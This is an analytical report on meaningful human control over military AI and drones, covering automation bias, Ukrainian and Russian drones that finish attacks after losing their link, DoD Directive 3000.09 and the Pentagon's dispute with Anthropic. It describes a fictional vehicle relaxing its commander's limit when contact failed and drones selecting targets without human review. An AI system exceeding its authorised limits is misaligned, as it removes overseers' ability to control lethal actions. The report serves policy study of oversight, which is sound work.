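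Even then, Lavender would not be clear evidence of automation bias. The officers described a wartime policy that let them act on the system's output without examining the data behind it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias from cases where soldiers trust software more than its accuracy warrants because they are following standing procedures. In those cases, they fault the senior commanders who wrote the procedures. This could explain how the reports and *Black Box Warfare* might both be right. Soldiers may distrust a machine when an experimenter leaves the decision to them, but approve its targets in a war when their superiors want more strikes. If so, the problem would be that soldiers lacked the power to refuse, and training them to be sceptical would not restore it.

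The Lavender case also has limits as a guide to teamed aircraft. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticism of one military system doesn't always apply to another, and that critics should name the system they mean. Lavender used records about people, whereas a drone's classifier uses radar tracks and images, so Lavender's error rate can't be applied to the drone. Approval times are easier to compare, because a pilot may have about as long to decide as the officers said they took.

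### Training and better evidence

Some evidence supports training people on a particular system's failures. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they heard that an adviser had been thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when they heard it was still in testing. The comparison group from the public responded almost equally to the two descriptions. The cadets were using information about reliability, as a pilot must when a classifier works well over the sea and badly over a city. But Kahn and colleagues did not test what caused the difference between the groups, and West Point teaches AI in general rather than the faults of one program.

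An air force could measure the effect directly by having instructors put known errors among a drone's recommendations in a simulator and record *c* and *r* for each pilot before and after training. The errors would have to be rare, as they would be in service. The test would also have to include aircraft that the software had failed to flag, or it would miss errors of omission. Instructors would have to repeat the test when the software changed.

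Showing people the machine's uncertainty has had poor results. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reviews three studies in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. In two of them, people saw both a similarity score and the software's verdict of match or mismatch. In the third, they saw only one or the other. The scores did not reduce reliance on wrong advice in any of the three. Explanations of the software's reasoning have mixed results. They help in some experiments, do nothing in others, and sometimes increase reliance on wrong advice, because being given an explanation makes people more trusting. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations reduced aversion among Israeli personnel, which is an improvement only if they accept more good recommendations without also accepting more bad ones.

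A score can also mislead. In earlier work by Kokje and others, people followed the software more when the researchers claimed it was more accurate, although its real accuracy stayed the same. A confidence score of 94 per cent is useful to a pilot only if about 94 in 100 labels with that score are correct in the conditions where the drone is flying.

Another idea is to have people record their own judgement before they see the advice. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer a person hears pulls their own towards it. Holbrook's volunteers did this and still gave up their answers in most disagreements, so recording a judgement first is not enough when people are unsure. Kokje and colleagues tried a related method, showing 80 volunteers the software's verdict only if they asked for it. The volunteers asked in about a quarter of trials, and overall they did no better than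 when the verdict was always visible. They followed the advice more when they had requested it, and missed useful corrections when they had not.

Recording a first judgement still has one clear use. It lets an investigator see how often people changed their minds and whether they were right to, which final approvals alone don't show. This method suits a planned strike better than an air fight, because a pilot with 12 seconds to decide has little time to judge twice, and can't form an independent first opinion if the drone has sent only a label.

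The case for independent evidence is the strongest among these measures, because such evidence gives the person a reason to reject wrong advice. The cadets did well in rounds where the picture itself showed that the advice was wrong. If a second sensor, with different weaknesses, contradicted the drone on four out of five wrong labels and the pilot acted on each contradiction, the pilot would match the reviewer who catches 80 per cent. The pilot would not need to be unusually sceptical, but would need time and, as the Patriot shootdowns showed, a second source that does not share the first one's faults. None of the experiments described here tested this with pilots and drones.

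### People as "handlers"

Some proposals would change how people relate to the machine rather than change its display. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that soldiers should begin by treating opaque autonomous systems much as they treat working dogs. The person would be a "handler", not a "user" or "deployer". A handler can't inspect a dog's reasoning, but can learn what it does well and badly, and is responsible for what happens after releasing it. Wood thinks this makes it clear who is responsible. He accepts that machines differ from animals in important ways and wants to drop the parts of the analogy that don't fit, so that people eventually regard the systems as collaborators.

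The most useful part is his account of trust, which draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. He separates trust in a system's performance (whether it is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). A targeting system might reliably find enemy vehicles but never take account of the civilians beside them. An operator who had seen it find 100 vehicles without an error would have good reason to trust its performance but no reason to trust it with the decision to attack, a difference that a single "trustworthiness" score would hide.

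The proposal is a philosophical argument, and the evidence on automation bias poses a problem for it. Holbrook's volunteers deferred more often to robots they thought intelligent, and slightly more often to those that talked with them. Encouraging pilots to see software as a collaborator could therefore weaken the scepticism a good handler needs. Assigning clear responsibility can also be unfair, because a handler may be blamed for a fault that only the manufacturer knew about, which puts the handler in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

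The analogy works best when one person trains with one system for a long time. A handler who knows a dog's habits can notice when it is behaving oddly. A pilot with four drones has less chance to notice odd behavior, and a software update between flights may change how all four behave.

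## Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after the radio link is lost

A pilot can overrule a drone only through a radio link. In the war in Ukraine, both armies jam these links along the front line, and drones often lose contact with their pilots before they reach a target. Engineers on both sides have responded by letting drones finish the attack alone. Most of these drones are small and cheap and fly without a crewed aircraft, so they aren't part of crewed–uncrewed teams. But an air force that sends uncrewed jets far ahead of their pilots must expect jamming too, and will have to decide whether a drone may still act on a pilot's decision once the pilot can no longer change it.

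### How a drone finishes the attack

Engineers call the steering of a weapon over its last stretch *terminal guidance*. Many attacks in Ukraine use first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from a camera on the drone. With terminal guidance, such an attack has four steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and finds it on the video.
2. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and the software locks on to it.
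3. The software looks for the marked object in each new picture and steers towards it.
4. If the link fails, the drone keeps following the object until it hits.

Pavlov and Hunder (2025) interviewed a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, for *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. He had used such a system to hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and said his unit could not have hit it otherwise.

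The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, connects to its operator through a satellite terminal, and a steep dive can make its antenna lose the satellite. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* attributes this explanation to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator interviewed by Business Insider. The operator may therefore lose contact just as the attack begins.

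Confirming a target can take only seconds. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video in which a drone loses its signal several times, displays a message that it is awaiting target confirmation, and locks on within about six seconds. The pilot may have been watching the target for longer, so the video doesn't show how carefully anyone considered the target.

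### Ranges, hit rates and numbers

The distance a drone covers alone varies. Developers of the TFL-1, a Ukrainian add-on module, claim that it guides a drone over the final 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Mex described setting his mark two or three kilometres from a car. At an assumed 25 metres a second, a drone needs 20 seconds to fly 500 metres and 100 seconds to fly 2.5 kilometres.

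According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate for manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent. Euromaidan Press reproduces a Forbes headline that gives a claimed rate of 80 per cent for drones with AI and adds that human pilots are still better. Neither figure comes from an independent test, and the difference between them doesn't measure what the software adds, because they come from different people and probably from different conditions. A drone that hits the object its pilot marked also counts as a success even if the pilot marked the wrong one.

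An operator quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that works poorly against moving vehicles. In the same article, Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs a technology company, says Russia did better by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps the video and can turn the drone away until the last moment. This preserves more human control than any terminal guidance does, but a jet can't trail a cable for hundreds of kilometres.

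By November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems, some of them in thousands of drones, according to Pavlov and Hunder. Ukraine and Russia each make several million drones a year, so drones with these systems were probably still a minority. The defence site Trench Art reports that FPV drones received AI targeting on a large scale from 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that serial production of the Russian Tyuvik, a light attack drone, began in mid-May 2025. The institute is independent of the drone's developers, but it relies on their claim that the Tyuvik strikes on its own after operators have chosen the target.

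### When the pilot has marked one vehicle

Ukraine's stated rule is that a human must make any decision to strike. Zhluktenko says the systems now in the field still largely keep a person in the loop. Whether an attack follows the rule depends on exactly what the person decided.

In the simplest case, a pilot sees a military truck and marks it, the link drops, and the drone hits the truck. The pilot's decision covers this attack, because the pilot judged that particular truck in that place a few seconds earlier and the software only kept the weapon pointed at it. This is much like firing a missile that nobody can recall, which Horowitz and Scharre accept as compatible with control.

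Even here, the software may partly select the target. Mex said engineers had trained his system on motorcycles, cars and other objects, and that once he sets a mark during the approach, it will "adjust" to the car. This helps when the pilot's video is breaking up. But if two cars are side by side, the software may have to select one, and it may not be the one the pilot meant.

The second case starts the same way, but after the drone locks on, an ambulance stops beside the truck or soldiers climb out with their hands up. The pilot could turn the drone away if the link still worked, but without it the drone keeps following the truck, which looks the same as before. The attack no longer responds to the reasons for it, so it fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition.

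The risk to bystanders depends on how long the drone flies alone. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 30 metres during the 20-second flight from 500 metres, and 150 metres during the 100-second flight from 2.5 kilometres. The area from which a passer-by could reach the truck is therefore 25 times as large in the longer flight. A pilot who locks on at 500 metres has a fair chance of seeing anyone who might walk into the blast, but at 2.5 kilometres the pilot is partly guessing. The pilot still chooses the truck in both cases, but their judgment of the danger to bystanders holds only while the surroundings stay roughly as they last saw them.

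### When the software picks the object

In the third case, a person chooses a place and a type of target, and the software finds a matching object there. Nobody looks at the object before the drone attacks it.

This may have happened on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for The New York Times, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out his evidence. Ukrainian experts believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a target like the station, and that the software then picks the final object, such as a propane tank. They point to four findings:

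- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- About six flew together, and none transmitted radio signals.
- They contained small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each.
- One computer held unencrypted images of the terrain, and code that the experts said showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

The first two findings are good evidence that nobody was steering. They don't show that the drone chose a target, because a drone without an antenna could fly to fixed coordinates. The evidence that it chose one depends on the code, and the account of the code comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but their article doesn't show the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, which identifies the computer but not what it was doing. Kateryna Bondar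 of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

The strike is poor evidence about how well the software recognises targets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The three civilians died because the drone navigated badly, and a pilot with live video might have avoided the wall. But people had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, which endangered civilians whether a person or the software picked the tank to hit. Semafor's *Fully autonomous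 Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts see these as deaths without a human in the loop, but that description is accurate only for the choice of the final object, not for the choice of the petrol station.

Ukraine has experimented with the same kind of weapon. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The New York Times that the country had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. According to Tom's Hardware, he also said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report of one such test, near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, as unconfirmed. Fedorov's statement makes that report more believable, although he may have meant a different event. These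 attacks fit Ukraine's rule only if choosing an area and a type of target counts as deciding to strike.

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones that it had smuggled close to them in trucks. Ukraine says that some of the drones lost their signal, kept to a planned route, and carried warheads that triggered automatically when they detected a target. Such a drone is much less likely to hit something civilian on an air base, where most things that look like bombers are bombers, than on a city street, where many of the things that look like trucks or fuel tanks are civilian.

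In the fourth case, the drone loses its first target and attacks another. Defenders may deliberately make it lose the first one. In Zaporizhzhia they have propped plastic sheeting around propane tanks to defeat image recognition, and a drone that can't find the propane tank it was sent to hit must give up or choose another target. The closest public evidence is about the V2U, a Russian attack drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that it lacks the parts needed for operator control and appears to select targets independently. This doesn't show a drone replacing a target that a person chose, so the fourth case remains mostly hypothetical.

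It could also happen by accident. Some guidance software automatically searches for a target it has lost. If the truck the pilot approved drives under trees and a similar one comes out, the software may follow the second truck, and the log will still show a human approval. If the pilot approved only the first truck, nobody has decided to attack the second. Approving "this truck or any other military truck on this road" would have been the kind of decision described in the third case.

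### Where the decision stops

The human decision stops covering the individual attack when software chooses which object the weapon will hit. In the second case, the decision is going out of date but still concerns the truck being attacked. In the third, it concerns only a description of a target, and in the fourth, it concerns a different truck from the one being attacked.

Not everyone would draw the line there. According to the philosopher Devitt, whose own proposal comes below, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and to be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. An operator can't do that once the drone has lost contact, however well they chose the target. British policy, by contrast, accepts that people can exercise control by setting a system's parameters, so the third case could count as a human decision under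 that policy.

Supporters of the British view can point out that commanders have long approved artillery fire at places they couldn't see. But a commander who knows what is in the target area knows roughly what a shell may hit, whereas a drone that searches for its own target may hit anything there that its classifier mistakes for one. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to guide drones to an area and then let them search for the target alone. He warns that if a drone must fly 200 kilometres by itself, an error on the way could make it a danger to civilians or friendly troops.

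### What a teamed jet could do

An uncrewed jet that flies ahead of its pilot needs a rule, set before takeoff, for what to do if it loses its radio link. The four main options each strike a different balance between military usefulness and human control.

| On losing the link, the drone | Military cost | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| Returns, or flies to where the link works | The enemy can drive it away with a jammer and save its missiles | No attack happens without a person who can still refuse it |
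| Continues the mission but holds fire | It can still search or act as a decoy, but can't shoot, even to protect its pilot | The person keeps every decision to use force, while software decides where the drone flies |
| Completes an attack that the pilot has authorised | It misses only new targets | The decision covers the chosen target, but the pilot can't withdraw it |
| Acts on broader orders given earlier | Jamming gains the enemy little | The person has chosen an area and a type of target, and software chooses the object |

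Something like the first two options already exists for drones that lose satellite navigation. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, the drone maker KrattWorks says that when jammers block the navigation signal, its aircraft can either return home or fly on until they recover it.

Letting a drone finish an authorised attack after losing its link seems a small step in Ukraine, where the last stretch may take only seconds. An uncrewed jet flying at 270 metres a second needs about three minutes to reach a firing position 50 kilometres away. In that time, the target may turn for home, or another radar may identify it as an airliner. An approval that remains valid after the link is lost therefore needs an expiry time, and the drone should have to confirm that it is still following the same aircraft.

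If the fourth option applied only after link loss, a drone that needed permission for every shot would stop needing it as soon as the enemy jammed the link, so the enemy would determine when human approval ended. An air force that wanted drones to attack on broad orders could avoid this by openly giving those orders for the whole mission. It would then have to defend them as its normal practice, not as an emergency measure.

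The US Air Force has promised that an operator will always keep command of a Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Taken literally, this rules out the fourth option and perhaps the third, because an operator has very little command over a drone without a link. General White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" could allow either option. Neither statement specifies what a drone should do when it loses contact.

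### Setting limits before the link fails

The third and fourth options rely on decisions that people make before the link fails, and some researchers want people to make those decisions more carefully. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, which would record what an autonomous system may and may not do while nobody can reach it. The idea comes from the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

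A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. Together they would rehearse missions in a simulator, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow them. The directive would describe the system, the conditions it can handle, such as terrain and weather, the missions it may perform, and the commander's attitude to risk. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's and require records for a later review.

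This would help with two of the conditions of control. A commander can consult a lawyer the day before, which a pilot with 25 seconds per decision can't do. The signature also identifies a responsible person, provided that the commander received the full facts and was free to refuse. Devitt claims that if the use of an autonomous weapon is ever justified, it ought to have a directive, but she doesn't recommend any particular weapon.

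The strongest objection is that circumstances change after the commander signs. Devitt raises it herself, citing evidence that care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways that few people foresee. She replies that a machine, unlike a person, can be limited to a few functions and can't depart from what the commander authorised. This addresses the risk that the machine will disobey, but if the order has become wrong, obedience makes things worse. Doctors and relatives can also look at the patient and interpret a care directive, while a jammed drone has nobody to interpret its order.

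A simple calculation shows why the length of the gap matters. Suppose that in each minute there is a 1 per cent chance of something happening that would make the commander withdraw an approval. The chance that the approval is out of date after *t* minutes is

1 − 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>.

If the chance that circumstances change after a human decision to attack is 1 per cent per minute, the chance that they have changed is 0.3 per cent after 20 seconds, 18 per cent after 20 minutes and 70 per cent after two hours. The 1 per cent is invented, and the true rate would be higher in a crowded air battle than over an empty sea. Somebody can therefore consistently accept a 20-second target lock and reject a directive from that morning, although both are decisions made in advance.

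A directive can include conditions for breaking off the attack, such as the target turning away or another aircraft coming close. These conditions can cover only changes that somebody foresaw and the drone's sensors can detect. For example, a drone that can't receive messages won't learn of a ceasefire.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) adopt Devitt's term but base it on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. In their version, the commander gives the machine a purpose, limits and an acceptable level of risk, and the machine plans its own actions. They argue that controlling a machine through a constant link gives the enemy something to attack, and that armed forces already assign responsibility through command.

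Their example is a fictional unarmed, uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to stay concealed and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the request doesn't get through at first, so the vehicle starts the detour. The commander receives the request partway through the detour and approves the new route.

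Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is, since waiting could kill the patient and a detour risks much less. But the vehicle relaxed the commander's limit because the link had failed, whereas Devitt expects a machine to stay within what its commander authorised. The two versions of meaningful human command therefore differ on what a machine should do when jamming cuts the link. If the vehicle were an armed jet and the limit were the edge of the area in which it could attack, the commander's approval might arrive after the missile had hit. An armed drone needs to hold fire if it reaches a limit and can't get an answer.

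## The US rules on human judgment over weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), limits what a weapon may do without new input from its operator. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must break off the attack unless it obtains that input.

The directive does not require a person to approve each lethal act. It lets software choose when to fire at a target a person has selected, and it permits weapons that select their own targets, usually after senior officials have approved the weapons.

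The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, first issued the directive in 2012. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted it, and his work with Michael Horowitz supplied several of the conditions of control. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) calls the 2023 version the first major update.

### Three kinds of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

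- A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may still find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and guide the missile.
- An *autonomous* weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Patriot in automatic mode fits this description.

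The class of a weapon therefore depends on whether an operator selects the target, not on who launches the weapon. An operator who selects a bomber as the target and leaves the timing to the software is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the missile launches a minute later without further human input.

Many ordinary missiles are semi-autonomous too. Some switch on their own seeker in flight and home in on whatever it detects. The directive accepts these if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the selected target. Otherwise the missile can hit the wrong target, as when a Patriot interceptor killed Lieutenant White after its seeker found his F/A-18 where the crew expected a missile.

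The directive also defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what their users *intend* them to do. A drone with software good enough to select targets could therefore count as semi-autonomous if the Air Force intended to use it only against targets chosen by a pilot. The directive forbids commanders to use such a drone as an autonomous weapon, or modify it to be one, without specific approval, unless the new use falls under an exemption.

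### Classifying a teamed aircraft

Suppose a fighter pilot leads one armed drone, and four aircraft that look hostile appear ahead of the drone. The drone's class depends on what the pilot has to decide.

| Design | Class under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No, if nobody intends to use the drone in an autonomous mode |
| The pilot approves an attack on those four aircraft | Semi-autonomous, because they form a specific group | No, on the same condition |
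| The drone attacks any bomber it finds in an area | Autonomous, even if the pilot can veto an attack | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

The second design depends on what counts as a group. The directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example and excludes a general class or type, such as one model of aircraft. The pilot can therefore select four particular bombers as a group, but not "any bomber of that type", even if those four are the only bombers in the area. If a fifth aircraft joins the formation, the pilot hasn't selected it, so the earlier approval shouldn't cover it. The directive doesn't specify how the software should treat aircraft that join later, so the programme's engineers would have to decide.

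The Air Force's statements about its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) could describe either the first design or the third. The directive permits both, but the third would normally have to pass a senior review.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

All three designs must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive doesn't define an appropriate level. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 text again omitted any clarification. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the reference to human judgment but called the omission a missed opportunity.

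The vagueness is useful because one standard has to cover both a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles and a strike that lawyers have studied for a week, and no single amount of judgment would suit both. If a person had to approve every shot, the gun would be useless. But a word that fits every case gives a programme manager little help with any particular one, and outsiders cannot use it to show that a programme has fallen short.

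The wording also concerns a weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it by allowing its operator to exercise judgment, even if the operator approves everything without looking. A separate clause requires the people who authorise and operate weapons to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, so careless approval would still breach policy. That clause doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or a limit on the number of drones per person.

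The directive is more exact about machines and displays. Displays must make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, a rule that addresses the confusion over the Patriot's launchers. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Weapons must undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and the directive lists jamming and lost communications among the possible causes of failure. Of the five conditions of control, the directive does the most for faithful execution and the least for time and attention.

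The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it leaves out much of the software around a weapon. It probably wouldn't cover a program at headquarters that recommends targets, though it might cover the same program inside an armed drone. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

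### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before it enters service. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

At the first review, the three officials check whether the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. At the second, they must confirm that the displays, training and tactics "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgment. They also check that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, lawyers have reviewed it, someone will monitor it in service, and engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

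An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Under General Jobe's idea of reprogramming drones between the morning and evening flights, someone would have to decide each time whether the changes were that large, and a squadron at war would have a strong incentive to decide they weren't.

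The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review, though not from its other rules:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that nobody intends to use in an autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great numbers. They may select only materiel (equipment) as targets.
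3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again by attacking materiel.
4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The second exemption includes "networked" defence, in which the weapon may be on a different platform from the one it protects. A drone that shot down missiles aimed at the crewed fighter it flies with could therefore qualify. Few people would object, since the missile has nobody aboard and the pilot could be killed within seconds.

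The third exemption is more troubling for teamed aircraft because it doesn't require the attack to be fast or massive. An enemy launcher tracking a drone threatens that drone, and the launcher is equipment even though soldiers operate it. On a broad reading, the drone could pick out and destroy the launcher in self-defence without any senior review, while its supervisor might be watching three other drones. The drafters may have had only incoming missiles and boats in mind, but the text doesn't limit the exemption to them.

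The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. DefenseScoop reported in June 2026 that the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the directive has affected, so outsiders can't easily learn how often officials use any of these routes.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. In April it approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without telling the public. The new edition isn't classified, but people outside the government can read only the 2018 edition. They know about the new one only through a Bloomberg report, which NDTV republished.

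A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This shift would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The doctrine also warns forces not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight, and says that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. It keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could prevent mistakes, for example by checking a target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

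When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But the assurance is too broad if it covers every weapon in service, because the directive treats some existing defences as autonomous weapons that select targets. The official could answer that older software such as the Patriot's isn't AI, or that intercepting a missile isn't a "critical operational decision", but nobody has published a definition of either term that would settle the question.

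### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The update must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and be consistent with the rest of the memorandum.

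The rest of the memorandum contains little on human judgment over force. It criticises competitors for neglecting "appropriate human oversight", and requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person on the loop can do. Its accountability section concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. An updated directive could comply with the memorandum whether it kept the 2023 standard word for word or dropped the senior review for many weapons.

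The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. A member of Congress questioned the plan in June, and DefenseScoop's report on it described the safeguards in the 2023 text, including limits on where a weapon can be used and a way to stop it.

News searches on 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no updated directive. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never become public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best available guide to the rules, and nobody outside the government can say what an update has changed or will change.

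### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots on 30 September. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, the command is to have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of these systems across the armed forces. Hegseth named the effort to build it Project Agincourt, after the battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army.

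Vincent (2026) obtained the project's timetable of 30 November and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs, the secretary can delegate powers he already has.

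Sources disagree on whether a new combatant command requires authorisation in law. Vincent reports that it does, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reads an existing statute as letting the president create one and notify Congress within 60 days, as he did with Space Command in 2019. On that reading, the command would need Congress mainly for Senate confirmation of its commander and for special powers over budgets and purchases. A Senate committee has drafted its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with authority to run operational tests.

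Creating the command wouldn't change who approves an attack, since Directive 3000.09 already applies to combatant commands. But its approved mission statement includes building uncrewed forces rapidly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange", so its commander will probably be judged on how many systems the command builds and how fast. If the same command also tests its weapons, it will be checking work that it is under pressure to finish. The directive makes the services and Special Operations Command responsible for designing weapons that allow human judgment and for training operators to exercise it. It doesn't name the new command, so an update should add the command to that list if it will develop weapons.

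The Army's orders of 1 October directly affect teamed aircraft because they call for faster fielding of autonomous fires and of crewed–uncrewed teaming by fiscal year 2028.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, disagree about whether a supplier may set a limit that US policy doesn't. The military was already using Claude on its classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Claude is not known to fly any teamed aircraft, but a rule on such limits would also apply to companies that make mission software for drones.

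Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. His first argument resembles General Jobe's reason for keeping people in charge of CCAs, and both would weaken as the technology improved. Anthropic did not object to military work in general. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, lists weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the uses the company allowed.

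Pentagon officials questioned whether they could depend on Claude during an operation if its maker had trained it to refuse some tasks. A refusal during a mission could be as dangerous as a lost radio link. The constitutional argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses force but have no such power over a company. NSPM-11 later made the Pentagon's position general policy. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the military depends, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

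When negotiations failed, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he formally did so four days later, on 3 March. The designation barred contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department. In August a federal judge in California rejected a separate designation made under a different law (TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*). But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

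According to RedState, the vote was 2–1 and depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The statute covers products that someone may manipulate to affect how they work. Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage. The majority replied that training a model to refuse tasks is manipulation, even with "noble intentions". It saw no conflict with the California ruling, because the law in that case concerns an "adversary", while this one concerns "any person".

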